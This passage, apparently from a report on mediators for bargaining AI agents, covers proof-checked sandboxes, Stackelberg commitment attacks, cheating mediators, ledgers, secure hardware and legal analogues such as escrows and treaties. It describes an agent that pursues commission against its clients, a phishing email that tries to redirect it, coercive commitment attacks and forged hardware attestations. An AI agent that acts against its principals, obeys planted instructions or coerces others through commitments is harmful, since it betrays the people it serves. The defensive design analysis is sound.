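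A mediator could instead confine the agents while they bargain. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a sealed environment, the Airlock, whose tools are an agent's only way to affect the outside world. The parties write their terms in a formal language. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the terms whatever happens next. A small program checks the proof and lets the action run only if the proof is valid.

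In one example, a travel agency's agent has €2,000 to spend on a family's trip and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but can't prove the hotel's rating is high enough, so the booking fails. An email then tells it to send the family's passport to an unapproved address, and that attempt fails too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's motives or recognize that the email is fraudulent.

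If a negotiator's only tool sent a sealed demand to the mediator, it couldn't deploy a smart contract or show B anything. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold even for a malicious agent, as long as the checker works and the tools behave as described. They have so far worked out the design only for one agent under one contract. It also binds only that agent, so A's owner could still lock in a demand elsewhere, or show B that it has chosen a negotiator that never gives way.

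### Who pays for the punishment

An agent that never joins has no deposit to lose, so other agents can punish it only by refusing its demands. Refusing also hurts the agent that refuses. If A has locked in a demand for 60 and B refuses, B loses the 40 it could have had. If the refusal persuades A to stop locking in demands, each agent that A meets later gets 50 instead of 40. B gains overall only if it meets A more than four more times.

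Suppose that A will meet 20 other agents once each. Together they gain 200 units from a refusal that costs B 40, but none of them wants to be the one that refuses. The mediator could collect 2.05 units from each and pay B 41 for refusing. Each would then gain almost 8 units overall, but would gain more if the others paid and it didn't. The mediator should therefore collect these payments in advance, as a condition of membership.

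The agents best placed to resist may even profit by going along. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies auctions of identical items in which bidders can make binding commitments that depend on each other's. If three bidders value an item at $6, $8 and $10, know each other's values, and compete for two items, the top two normally each pay slightly over $6. But the $10 bidder could commit to bid two cents if the others commit to bid one cent, and slightly over $6 otherwise.

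| Bidder's value | Gain in the normal auction | Average gain if all comply |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $0 | about $3 |
| $8 | about $2 | about $4 |
| $10 | about $4 | about $10 |

The two lower bidders comply because each has an even chance at the second item and expects to do better than before. The auctioneer's revenue falls from about $12 to a few cents. If a mediator charged for its services by auction, its clients could reduce its revenue in the same way.

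### Stackelberg attacks

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a choice to rule out some of one's own later moves. In this model, deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. With one contract, the model reproduces the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 idea of a leading firm that commits and a rival that then responds. With two contracts, the first can depend on what the second does.

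Landis and Schwartzbach use the term "Stackelberg attack" for an agent's use of such commitments to change the outcome of a game. Their *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives a simple example. One player has a coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the threat of annihilation is empty and the first player keeps the coin. But if the second player has already deployed a contract that triggers annihilation unless it receives the coin, the first player hands the coin over.

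Contracts like these can create a race where there was none. On the shared computing cluster, each agent gets 50 if both help, and an agent that free-rides while the other helps gets 60. Without such contracts, A gained nothing by locking in a choice first. Now suppose A deploys a contract that depends on B's. If B commits to helping, A will help with 45 percent probability and free-ride otherwise. If B doesn't commit, A will always free-ride.

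| B's response | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to helping | 55.5 | 22.5 |
| Helps without committing | 60 | 0 |
| Free-rides | 20 | 20 |

B does best to commit and accept 22.5. If B had deployed the same contract first, it would have received the 55.5. Both agents therefore have a reason to deploy first. If both deploy before seeing the other's contract, they may both free-ride and get 20 each. A designer who has ruled out a commitment race should check again whenever the agents gain a new way to commit.

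The attacker can sometimes take the entire gain. In Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, a row of vendors sell identical popsicles worth $1 to a customer who starts at the first stall and dislikes walking. If a popsicle is worth 10 percent less to the customer at each further stall, the first vendor can normally charge only 10 cents. But the first vendor can commit to charging nothing unless every other vendor commits to charging $1. The other vendors comply because they can no longer make a sale by undercutting, and the customer pays the first vendor the full dollar. Landis and Schwartzbach judged in 2024 that nobody could yet deploy this attack, partly because blockchains supported too few instructions, but that agents would have a strong incentive to use it once they could.

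An agent can also use a commitment to make another agent forfeit its deposit. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* analyses a system in which a buyer and a seller each put down a deposit, and a buyer who falsely disputes a delivery forfeits theirs. Suppose an item costs 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, whose deposit is 30. The buyer gains 40 from an honest sale. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to falsely disputing the right one. The buyer then gains 10 by complying and nothing by refusing, so they comply and lose the deposit. The seller gains nothing except the buyer's loss. A similar system resists the attack because the seller must risk a deposit of their own to contest the dispute, and the arbiter sometimes makes mistakes. Anyone who asks agents for deposits should check whether one agent can force another to forfeit.

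In general, it is computationally hard to determine whether a game is open to such attacks. There is an efficient method for games with two players who can see every earlier move, but it does not cover sealed submission, which hides moves, or large marketplaces, which have many players.

A third party can sometimes protect the victim by threatening the attacker. Landis and Schwartzbach show that this works only if the third party commits before the attacker does. Their example is the letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy could read the letters and had already committed to attack if the prime minister ordered retaliation. The order would then invite the attack it was supposed to deter. Likewise, A might commit to demand 80 from any agent that joins a fund to punish outside commitments. The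 mediator should therefore have its penalties in force before agents can make such threats.

### Cheating with an innocent explanation

A mediator can cheat in ways that neither agent would notice alone. Economists have studied this problem in auctioneers. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call an auctioneer's deviation from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone really bid $99. One Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

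A mediator between A and B could cheat in the same way. Suppose both demand 40, so that each should get half of the remaining 20 units. The mediator tells A that B demanded 60, and tells B that A demanded 60. Each agent accepts 40, and the mediator keeps 20. A and B could catch this by comparing what the mediator told them, but not if they have closed every channel except the mediator's, as the previous section suggested they might. They need a second channel that opens after the deadline and shows both of them the same record.

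Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction can't have all three of the following properties if it maximises the seller's revenue and only winners pay:

- Each bidder bids only once.
- Bidders do best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do.
- The auctioneer has no profitable safe deviation, which makes the auction credible.

A sealed auction in which the winner pays their own bid is credible because the price doesn't depend on bids the winner can't see. An auction with rising prices is credible because a fake bid might drive away the real bidder. A mediator therefore has fewer opportunities to cheat if what it gives an agent depends only on things that agent can check.

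Making winners pay their own bids isn't enough to keep an auctioneer honest if the auctioneer has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller who contacts two bidders privately, one after the other. Each values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows whether its cost is 0 or 0.7. A seller with zero cost gets an offer of 1.67 from the first bidder, then pretends to the second that its cost is 0.7 and that it can't accept less than 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller takes the 1.67, for an average of 1.83. The first bidder would foresee this and bid less.

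Publicly announcing the minimum price before taking bids restores credibility, although the seller could still collude with a bidder beforehand. Publishing a mediator's rules serves the same purpose if both agents see them before the mediator receives anything. The mediator can publish a hash of its program at the same time so the agents can check for changes. It can also allow later changes only if both agents sign them.

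Bribery is harder to catch when the outcome is random. If the agents trust the mediator to flip a coin between 60–40 and 40–60, winning is worth 20 units more than losing. A corrupt mediator could invite bids and collect almost 20, leaving the winner with little more than the loser's 40. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem with traffic signals. A driver who gets 4.3 on average from an honest signal could get 7 every time by bribing whoever controls it. A single signal can't reveal the bribe, because an honest one could have come out the same way. Records of many flips can help reveal bias, since a fair coin favours a given side in 15 or more of 20 flips only about 2 percent of the time. But A and B may have only one dispute, so they need the mediator to publish its results for all clients.

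### Putting the mediator on a public ledger

The agents could replace the institution with a smart contract on a blockchain. The contract would store the hashes of their demands, enforce the deadline and apply the settlement rule. Even its creators couldn't change it. This would largely prevent the lie about two demands of 60, since both agents would see the same record. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which any bidder can send a message to all the others, an approach that removes the need for a blockchain, according to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026).

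Sun and colleagues describe two ways to ensure that a commitment device does what it should. One is to attach a cryptographic proof to each result, but in 2023, proving that a neural network the size of GPT-2 had run correctly took 10 to 20 times as long as running it. The other is to assume that everyone follows the rules, watch for violations and punish them. Most deployed systems did this, but it fails when someone can gain more from a single violation than they would lose from the punishment. Sun and colleagues cite an April 2023 attack that exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

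Blockchains also have insiders, the operators who order transactions. They can simulate different orderings to find the most profitable one. They cannot learn a sealed demand from its hash, but they can leave B's submission out of a block. Landis and Schwartzbach note that Ethereum's operators are publicly known up to 64 blocks ahead, so A would know whom to bribe if the deadline fell on a particular block. The mediator can make bribery more expensive by accepting submissions over, say, 50 blocks, so that A has to bribe every operator in that window.

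Boomerang is more exposed, since operators can also sell first place. Identity checks might not help much. Sun and colleagues consider them impractical against collusion because software agents can easily operate under several identities.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. A mediator could use one as follows:

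1. The operator loads the mediator's published program into the protected area.
2. The processor signs a statement identifying the program. This is called remote attestation.
3. A and B check the signature against the chip maker's records, then send their demands in encrypted form.
4. The program decrypts both demands at the deadline, applies the settlement rule and publishes the result.

The same hardware can prove that a program has deleted what it learned. *Conditional Recall* suggests that an auctioneer that verifiably forgets losing bids can't exploit them later, and a mediator could forget rejected demands in the same way. The paper also cites tests in which protecting data on Nvidia's Hopper processors slowed them by at most 7 percent, so the agents themselves might run inside the protected hardware.

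Forgetting also gives agents a new way to lock in a demand. In another example from *Conditional Recall*, a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a carpet offers $4,000, while the seller asks for $10,000. Normally each holds out in the hope that the other will give up. But if the buyer visibly and repeatedly erases all memory of how long they have been haggling, delay can't wear the buyer down, so the seller accepts $4,000 immediately. An agent running on secure hardware could erase its memory this way outside the mediator and prove it to its opponent.

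Users of secure hardware still have to trust several parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, lists the chip maker, its firmware and whoever physically holds the machine. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is correct, so A and B still need to check the mediator's code for errors.

Physical access is a serious weakness. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks insert a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The processor encrypts the same data in the same place identically each time, so the attacker can work out secrets from the encrypted traffic. On some Intel systems these include the key that signs attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that TEE.fail took about 15 minutes and produced a forged attestation with nonsensical contents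 that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Flashbots, whose Ethereum block-building system was one of the targets, replied that the researchers had attacked a test version in a lab and that its production system restricts what operators can do.

Fixing the encryption requires new processors, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them. The proposed alternative is for a trusted organisation to sign a certificate for each chip it guards. Anyone checking an attestation can then also check that the chip is on the organisation's list, and this extra check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. Forged attestations also make it matter who hosts an Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host one because the parties verify the software rather than the host, but a forged attestation undermines that verification.

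Guarding the building may not be enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret that one generation of AMD server chips uses to derive its attestation keys.

### Choosing and combining the three

| | Trusted institution | Public ledger | Secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Staff can read the demands | Hashes hide the demands, but everyone sees who has submitted | The host can't read the demands unless it breaks the chip |
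| Simultaneity | The institution can open both demands together, or leak one | The last agent to reveal can stay silent, so the rules must penalise silence | The program opens both, but the host can switch it off |
| Enforcement | Fines, exclusion and courts | Automatic, but only for assets on the ledger | Automatic, but only for what the program controls |
| Main point of failure | The institution | Errors in the contract, or bribed operators near the deadline | The chip maker and the host |
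| Signs of a breach | Some clients do better than chance in the pooled records | Valid submissions are missing, or an insider's transactions sit next to them | A chip isn't on the host's list, or seems to be in two places at once |

These signs miss a lot, including bribes paid outside the ledger and good forgeries of an attestation. An auditor can test any of the three designs by entering disputes under a false name and sealing 60 or 40 at random. If opponents tend to demand 40 when the auditor has sealed 60, and 60 when it has sealed 40, someone is leaking its choices.

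Each agent could also encrypt its demand, record it on a ledger, and split the key between two keepers, such as an institution and a secure machine run by someone else. If each keeper independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of an early leak, which requires both to fail, is 0.25 percent. But either keeper can block the opening by failing, and the chance that at least one fails is 9.75 percent. With three keepers, any two of whom can open the demands, the chances of a leak and of a blocked opening are each about 0.7 percent.

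These figures depend on the failures being independent. TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit the same kind of encryption, which Sakurai says is common to current secure server chips. One attack could therefore compromise three secure machines, so a mix of institutions and machines with different owners would be safer.

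## What sealed offers, escrow and conditional treaties show

Courts, insurers and governments have used simple mediators for decades, mostly to reduce delay or free-riding. Few of these mediators had to deal with someone who gained by committing first, but their records show how people respond to design choices such as keeping failed offers secret or making a promise depend on how many others join.

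### Settlement escrows

Lawsuits often settle only shortly before trial, after years of legal fees. Gertner and Miller (1994), in *Settlement Escrows*, attribute part of the delay to what an offer reveals. A plaintiff who suggests a modest sum early seems to have a weak case, so the defendant can reply with a lower offer, while staying silent may suggest a strong case and attract a better offer. Each side therefore has a reason to wait for the other to make the first reasonable offer.

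A settlement escrow hides the offers:

1. The plaintiff privately gives a neutral agent, such as the court clerk, a demand, and the defendant gives the agent an offer.
2. If the offer exceeds the demand, the case settles at the midpoint. A demand of $40,000 and an offer of $50,000 lead to a settlement of $45,000.
3. Otherwise the agent says nothing, not even whether the other side submitted a figure.

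The silence protects a plaintiff who asked for little. A defendant who made no offer, or one too low for any plaintiff to accept, learns nothing from the silence and can't use the modest demand against the plaintiff. But a defendant who made a serious offer and hears nothing will conclude that the plaintiff's case is strong, so a plaintiff with a weak case can still gain something by asking for too much.

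Gertner and Miller want courts to provide the settlement escrow by default. People with weak cases gain the most from an escrow, so proposing one signals weakness, just as a modest offer does. A plaintiff who doesn't want to settle through it can always demand an astronomical sum. AI agents that fear looking weak if they join a mediator have the same problem, and automatically enrolling every agent removes the signal.

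They also advise against a second round unless the two sides have learned something new since the first, because a litigant who expects another round will open with an aggressive demand and save the reasonable one for later.

Babcock and Landeo tested the idea in a laboratory in *Settlement escrows* (2004), following Gertner and Miller's model. In that model only the plaintiff knows the size of the damage. The plaintiff makes a demand, the defendant can reply with one counter-offer, and each refusal costs both sides money. Ring (2012), in *A New System for Managing and Resolving Monetary Claims*, reports that subjects who could use an escrow settled 69 percent of the time, against 49 percent for those who could not. They settled at an earlier stage more than twice as often, and their litigation costs were 37 percent lower. Their settlements also covered a larger share of the true damage.

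Gertner and Miller expect an escrow to work less well when a defendant wants a reputation for toughness that will deter later lawsuits. Agents in a commitment race may have that motive too. Lawyers can demand $90,000 in a letter and then submit a sealed offer of $50,000. An agent that has locked in a demand for 60 units can't do this, because the lock also applies to its sealed offer.

An escrow for agents A and B would also have to allow compatible demands that both prefer to the race. Suppose the race is worth 45 to each agent, and they return to it if their sealed demands are incompatible. If they can seal only 60 or 40, an agent facing a sealed 60 gets 40 by sealing 40, but 45 by sealing 60 and returning to the race. Both therefore seal 60, and the race resumes. If they can also seal 50, two demands of 50 are an equilibrium, because an agent that asks for more triggers the race and gets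 45 instead of 50.

### Blind bidding on the internet

Cybersettle, a New York company, has run a commercial version since 1998, mostly for insurance claims. It had processed 100,000 transactions by December 2004 (Claims Journal, 2004), and Westfair Online later reported nearly 200,000 settled claims. New York City tried the system on personal injury claims in 2004, and the city comptroller's office credited it with saving more than $11 million in legal fees in the first year. A city official told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to reveal its top offer before a lawsuit, which made early settlement difficult. The magazine reports that about 60 percent of cases entered into the system settled within 60 days. These figures cover only cases that someone chose to enter, and many of those might have settled anyway.

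Low participation was a weakness. In 2004 plaintiffs' lawyers responded to almost half of the online offers that their opponents made, up from earlier years, when many were wary of settling online. Some courts have since adopted Gertner and Miller's approach. In January 2021 Manhattan's civil court began automatically referring eligible small claims of up to $10,000 to a free blind-bidding site (Wilmet, 2021, *New York Court Launches ODR Pilot Program for Small Claims Cases*).

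Some bidding sites also settle cases in which the offer and the demand nearly meet. Under a typical rule, a case settles if the defendant's offer, raised by 30 percent, would reach the plaintiff's demand. An offer of 50 and a demand of 60 produce a payment of 55. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested this rule on 160 people who bargained for 40 rounds with changing partners. Each plaintiff had a private minimum and each defendant a private maximum, all between 0 and 100.

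Without the margin, the defendant paid the plaintiff's demand if the defendant's offer was at least that high. The offer affected only whether the case settled, and defendants offered within about 6 percent of their true maximum. With the margin, a lower offer could also lower the price. Defendants then offered about 15 units less when the two sides' limits usually left plenty of room for a deal, and about 6 units less when there was less room. Plaintiffs' demands hardly changed.

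| | Pair's average earnings per round, no margin | With a 30 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of room for a deal | 37.6 | 32.7 |
| Less room for a deal | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Softening near misses cost the bargainers money in one setting and gained them nothing in the other. This is laboratory evidence that designers should expect bargainers to demand more under a gentler settlement rule.

### Final-offer arbitration

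An ordinary arbitrator can impose any outcome, but in final-offer arbitration the arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' proposals, so a greedy proposal risks losing to a moderate one. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s, and the United States has used it since 2022 for disputes over out-of-network medical bills.

How far this moderates demands depends on how well the two sides can predict the arbitrator. Suppose A and B each propose a division of the 100 units, and the arbitrator picks the proposal closer to its preferred share for A. Both sides know that this share is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 60. If A asks for 60 and B proposes to give A 40, each wins half the time and A gets 50 on average. If A asks for 62 instead, it wins only 45 percent of the time and averages 49.9. If A asks for 58, it wins 55 percent of the time but also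 averages 49.9. So A does best by asking for 60, the highest share that the arbitrator might favour.

If the arbitrator might prefer any share from 20 to 80, the best proposals are 80 and 20. The procedure then amounts to a coin flip between two lopsided divisions, though it still prevents a clash. If both sides know that the arbitrator prefers exactly 50, both propose 50. A mediator that uses this rule should therefore publish a precise standard, although the agents may then race to influence it.

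The order of events also matters. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, paired a player who knew whether their case was strong or weak with one who didn't. The uninformed player could make one offer. If the informed player refused it, each paid 75 cents and a computer arbitrated. The arbitrator's preferred payment was between $0.50 and $3.00 in weak cases and between $2.50 and $5.00 in strong ones.

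When the players exchanged binding proposals first and could then settle, they went to arbitration about as often as under ordinary arbitration (an estimated 4 percentage points less often). When they could settle only before submitting proposals, they went to arbitration 19 points more often than when they exchanged proposals first. Earlier experiments had found 5 to 12 points more disputes under final-offer than under ordinary arbitration, but in all of them the players negotiated before submitting proposals. The American Arbitration Association's default rules have the parties exchange proposals two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to settle.

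A mediator for AI agents could copy this order. It would open both sealed proposals, give A and B an hour to agree on something else, and choose one of the two only if they failed to. The agents would see both proposals while they bargained, but neither could use the hour to lock in a better one.

People sometimes rely on an arbitrator instead of bargaining. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites field evidence that making arbitration available raises the number of disputes, although experienced bargainers have fewer of them. Final-offer arbitration can also favour the better-informed side. When American regulators considered it for the merger of AT&T and Time Warner, critics objected that television distributors would have to submit final offers without knowing what similar distributors paid.

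### Treaties that wait for enough members

Some treaties bind nobody until enough states have joined, so a state can ratify early without the risk of being bound while its rivals stay free.

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in December 2015, could take effect only once it had at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It took effect in November 2016. No single country produces 45 percent of emissions, so none could block it alone.

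The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the conference that negotiated the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996. By September 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, according to Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Those 178 include only 35 of the 44 named states, according to a joint declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty had still not taken effect in 2026, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026).

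Requiring every state to ratify can make a treaty likely to fail even when each state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, all 44 would ratify only about 10 percent of the time. A treaty that needed any 40 of them would take effect about 93 percent of the time. In practice, one state's decision can affect another's, which can make failure more likely. The United States Senate voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Russia revoked its 2000 ratification in November 2023 and cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

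A lower threshold would have exposed the treaty's members, because a test ban that bound some nuclear powers but not their rivals would have left the rivals free to test. Two agents can't lower the threshold, since a promise by B to demand 40 that took effect without A's agreement would hand A the 60. With many agents, a designer has to choose between requiring every agent to join, which lets one refusal block the agreement, and a lower threshold, which can leave some agents outside and free to lock in demands against the members. A required member can also demand something in return for its consent, because the agreement can't take effect without it.

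The test-ban treaty's organisation has spent over 20 years building systems that detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world, even though the treaty hasn't reached its threshold for taking effect. A mediator's monitoring could likewise start before any agent's commitment becomes binding, so that agents can see whether it works before they depend on it.

Even after the test-ban treaty enters into force, a state will be able to withdraw with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A promise with this exit isn't a commitment, but the notice period is still useful if it gives the other parties time to respond. Six months may be enough time to respond to a nuclear test. Agents that can deploy a locked subagent in a second may need a rule that stops a departing member from making demands until the others have left too.

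### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge lets each participant set its own threshold instead of applying a single one to every member. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies a mechanism in which each agent announces that it will contribute to a shared project if at least a number it chooses of agents contribute in total.

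Suppose five agents can each pay 50 units towards a project, and each payment is worth 20 units to all five. An agent that pays alone loses 30. If three pay, each of them gains 10, so an agent can't lose by committing to pay only if at least three agents do. If all five set this threshold at five, all contribute and each gains 50. Anyone who backed out would cancel the project and gain nothing. But if four of them had set a threshold of four, the fifth could stay out and collect 80 from their payments. High thresholds deter free-riders, but they also let a few refusals block the project, like the list of 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect.

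Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if agents make only announcements that can't leave them worse off, and gradually switch to ones that serve them better, every lasting outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make everyone better off.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar mechanism for national laws. It is modelled on a compact among American states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote. Each country would pass a law setting how much it will cut emissions for each level of cuts elsewhere. The cuts would become binding as soon as the laws were compatible, with no treaty to negotiate. If the laws were compatible with more than one set of cuts, the mechanism would pick the largest.

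In one example, country A passes a law offering one tonne of cuts for every two tonnes of global cuts, up to 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering 8 billion if global cuts reach 30 billion. Together, the four laws bind the countries to cut 34 billion tonnes. If D never passes its law, the other three can reach at most 26 billion, which is less than B and C require, so nobody has to cut anything.

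A similar rule would settle the ambiguity when A and B each commit to "40 if the other demands 40, otherwise 60". A mediator that always chose the lowest demands consistent with both commitments would give each agent 50.

The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In a simple simulated game, software agents that learned by trial and error did significantly better with it than with no negotiation, though they didn't reach the outcome the theory predicts. Heitzig and colleagues also tested the mechanism in a detailed model of the climate and the economy, but found the results too inconclusive to rely on. They assumed in every simulation that countries would comply. To get real countries to comply, they suggest monitoring, sanctions and lawsuits by citizens against their own governments.

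They also point out that timing could matter in two ways. Countries with faster legislatures might gain by passing their laws first, because later countries would have to write theirs in matching terms. This is a small race over the terms of the mechanism itself. Countries that already cut emissions unconditionally have less left to offer, so an agent that expects such a mechanism may hold back concessions until it exists.

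### When one side has already locked its demand

In all of these institutions, a party can still commit outside. They differ in what happens next.

| Institution | What makes parties take part | What enforces the result | If one side has already locked a high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement escrow | A court's default rule, or both sides' consent | The court | The offers don't cross, and the case goes on towards trial |
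| Online blind bidding | A choice by an insurer or city, or a court's referral | Courts, as with any settlement | The bids don't cross, and the case goes on towards trial |
| Final-offer arbitration | A law, a regulator or an earlier contract | Courts | The arbitrator can choose the other side's proposal |
| Treaty with a threshold | Each state's own choice | Monitoring, and at worst referral to the UN Security Council | The treaty starts without that state, or never starts |
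| Conditional pledges | Each country's own choice | That country's own courts | The other side's pledge lapses |

Final-offer arbitration is most directly relevant to first-mover threats. A has no reason to rush to lock in a demand for 60 if an arbitrator can choose B's proposal and a court will enforce the award. The protection comes from the court's power of enforcement. But if A has arranged for the 100 units to be destroyed unless it gets 60, an award in B's favour triggers the destruction.

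Conditional pledges don't help much in a race. The theory behind them assumes that contributing always requires some sacrifice, as cutting emissions does. In the 100-unit example, contributing corresponds to demanding 40, which is already B's best reply once A has locked in a demand for 60. If A refuses to join, B's pledge lapses, but B still demands only 40.

Escrows appear to cope with stubborn litigants partly because the dispute goes to court if the parties don't settle. Suppose a lawsuit is worth $10,000 and each side has an even chance of winning. The defendant expects to lose $5,000 at trial, so a plaintiff who locks a demand for $6,000 can force the defendant to pay it only if a trial would cost the defendant more than $1,000. The prospect of a verdict limits what a lock can win because it gives each side a decent payoff from conflict. In the 100-unit example, both sides get nothing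 if they clash, so A can take 60.

Ring's own system shows how much depends on this fallback. Ring is a lawyer and a principal of the company that offers it. One party can start the process alone by secretly entering a binding figure and setting a deadline. The other party can then secretly enter its own figures and revise them until the deadline. If the starting party's figure is at least as good for the other party as one of those figures, the case settles at the starting party's figure. If not, each party can get a certificate of its offer, to make its opponent look foolish if the opponent does badly at trial.

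If a coin flip would otherwise decide a $10,000 dispute, Ring expects both parties to enter $5,000. A party can even force the other to do so by cutting off all communication, much like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages. But if A used the system to divide the 100 units, it could enter 60, and B would do best to accept 40 because the alternative is nothing. A would have the first-mover advantage even though B never saw the demand.

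People can also lock themselves in without meaning to. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which pairs of students negotiated over a motorcycle accident for which the plaintiff was suing for $100,000. They had six five-minute rounds. At the end of each, both sides submitted figures, and the case settled at the midpoint if these overlapped. All the students read the same file, but those who knew beforehand which side they would represent guessed the judge's award with more bias towards their own side, and settled less often, than those who learned their side after reading. Landeo also cites a model in which this bias acts as a commitment device for whoever receives an offer, and makes deals less likely.

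### Where AI agents differ

AI agents could bargain far faster than lawyers, so rules that matter little between lawyers could matter a lot between agents. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units through an escrow that lets A revise its demand freely, and B has sealed a demand for 40. A can start at 99 and go down one unit at a time until the demands fit. A gets 60 without committing to anything, and software could finish the search in less than a second. Human bidders can use some systems that allow free revision without much harm. In England, a tool that let both sides change their bids any number of times settled a court claim of about £2,000 within an hour, according to its mediator's account in the Law Gazette. An escrow for AI agents should probably accept one figure from each side and then close.

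Copying undermines any rule that counts members. An agent that can create 55 copies of itself could meet a 55-member threshold on its own, or make it look as if a shared project had enough contributors. The Paris Agreement's other condition, that members account for a minimum share of emissions, is harder to fake. A mediator could likewise count the computing power or money that members put under its control.

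A developer could also give a copy of its agent the whole file of a dispute, ask it for a fair settlement, and only then tell it which side it represents. Babcock's students were less biased when they learned their side late, and a developer can arrange this more reliably for software than for a lawyer who already has a client.

Inspectable code could let a mediator check the compliance that Heitzig and colleagues had to assume. But it could also defeat an escrow, or any other sealed submission, by letting B predict A's demand from A's code.

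The largest difference is that the agents have no court above them. Courts supply the escrow's default rule, the arbitrator's authority and a tolerable fallback when talks fail. Agents under one legal system may still have all three through their owners, but agents that answer to rival governments are closer to the states in the test-ban treaty, which can at most refer a violation to the Security Council.

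A deposit can partly replace a court. In Bracht and Feltovich's *Efficiency in the trust game* (2007), one player decided whether to hand money to another, who could share the proceeds or keep them all. Before that decision, the second player could place a sum in escrow, which they would lose if they kept everything. When the sum was large enough, the pair reached the efficient outcome. A large enough deposit could likewise hold an AI agent to a mediator's decision without a court.

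## Testing mediators with AI agents

Researchers have offered mediators to small programs that learn a game by playing it many times and to language models that read the rules and then choose. Both kinds of agent often delegate to the mediator. But nearly all of these experiments use games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where delegating lets agents avoid mutual defection and no agent could do better by committing to a choice first.

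### Mediators that learn alongside the agents

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. In each game, every agent chose whether to act alone or let the mediator act for it. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward, while the mediator learned to maximise the total reward of the agents it acted for.

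In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents nearly always defected without the mediator, but joined it about 96 percent of the time once they could. The mediator learned to cooperate only when both had joined. It did worse when three agents could contribute to a shared project. Each agent gains 1 if all three contribute, but if only two do, they gain one third each and the one that doesn't gains four thirds. The mediator contributed for any two agents that joined, so the third did better by staying out.

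Ivanov and colleagues then penalised the mediator during training if an agent would have done better by making the opposite choice about joining. The improved mediator learned a version of fighting only some of the time. It contributed for a pair in 77 percent of cases, close to the 75 percent that would make the third agent indifferent between joining and staying out. With ten agents, the average reward rose from 0.005 to 0.827 on a scale from 0 to 1.

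Ivanov and colleagues argue that outsiders can't exploit a mediator in two-agent games, because a mediator acting for one agent has no reason to help the other. Their argument holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma but not for the 100-unit example, where A can profit by staying out if the mediator yields on B's behalf. A mediator trained for a commitment race would need the penalty even with two agents.

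Agents also refused to join a mediator that maximized the total reward at their expense. In one game, the total is highest when the first agent gets 5 and the second gets nothing, although each can get 1 by defecting. The second agent almost never joined the simple mediator. The improved mediator mixed this outcome with mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2. The second agent then averaged about 1.2 and joined 98 percent of the time.

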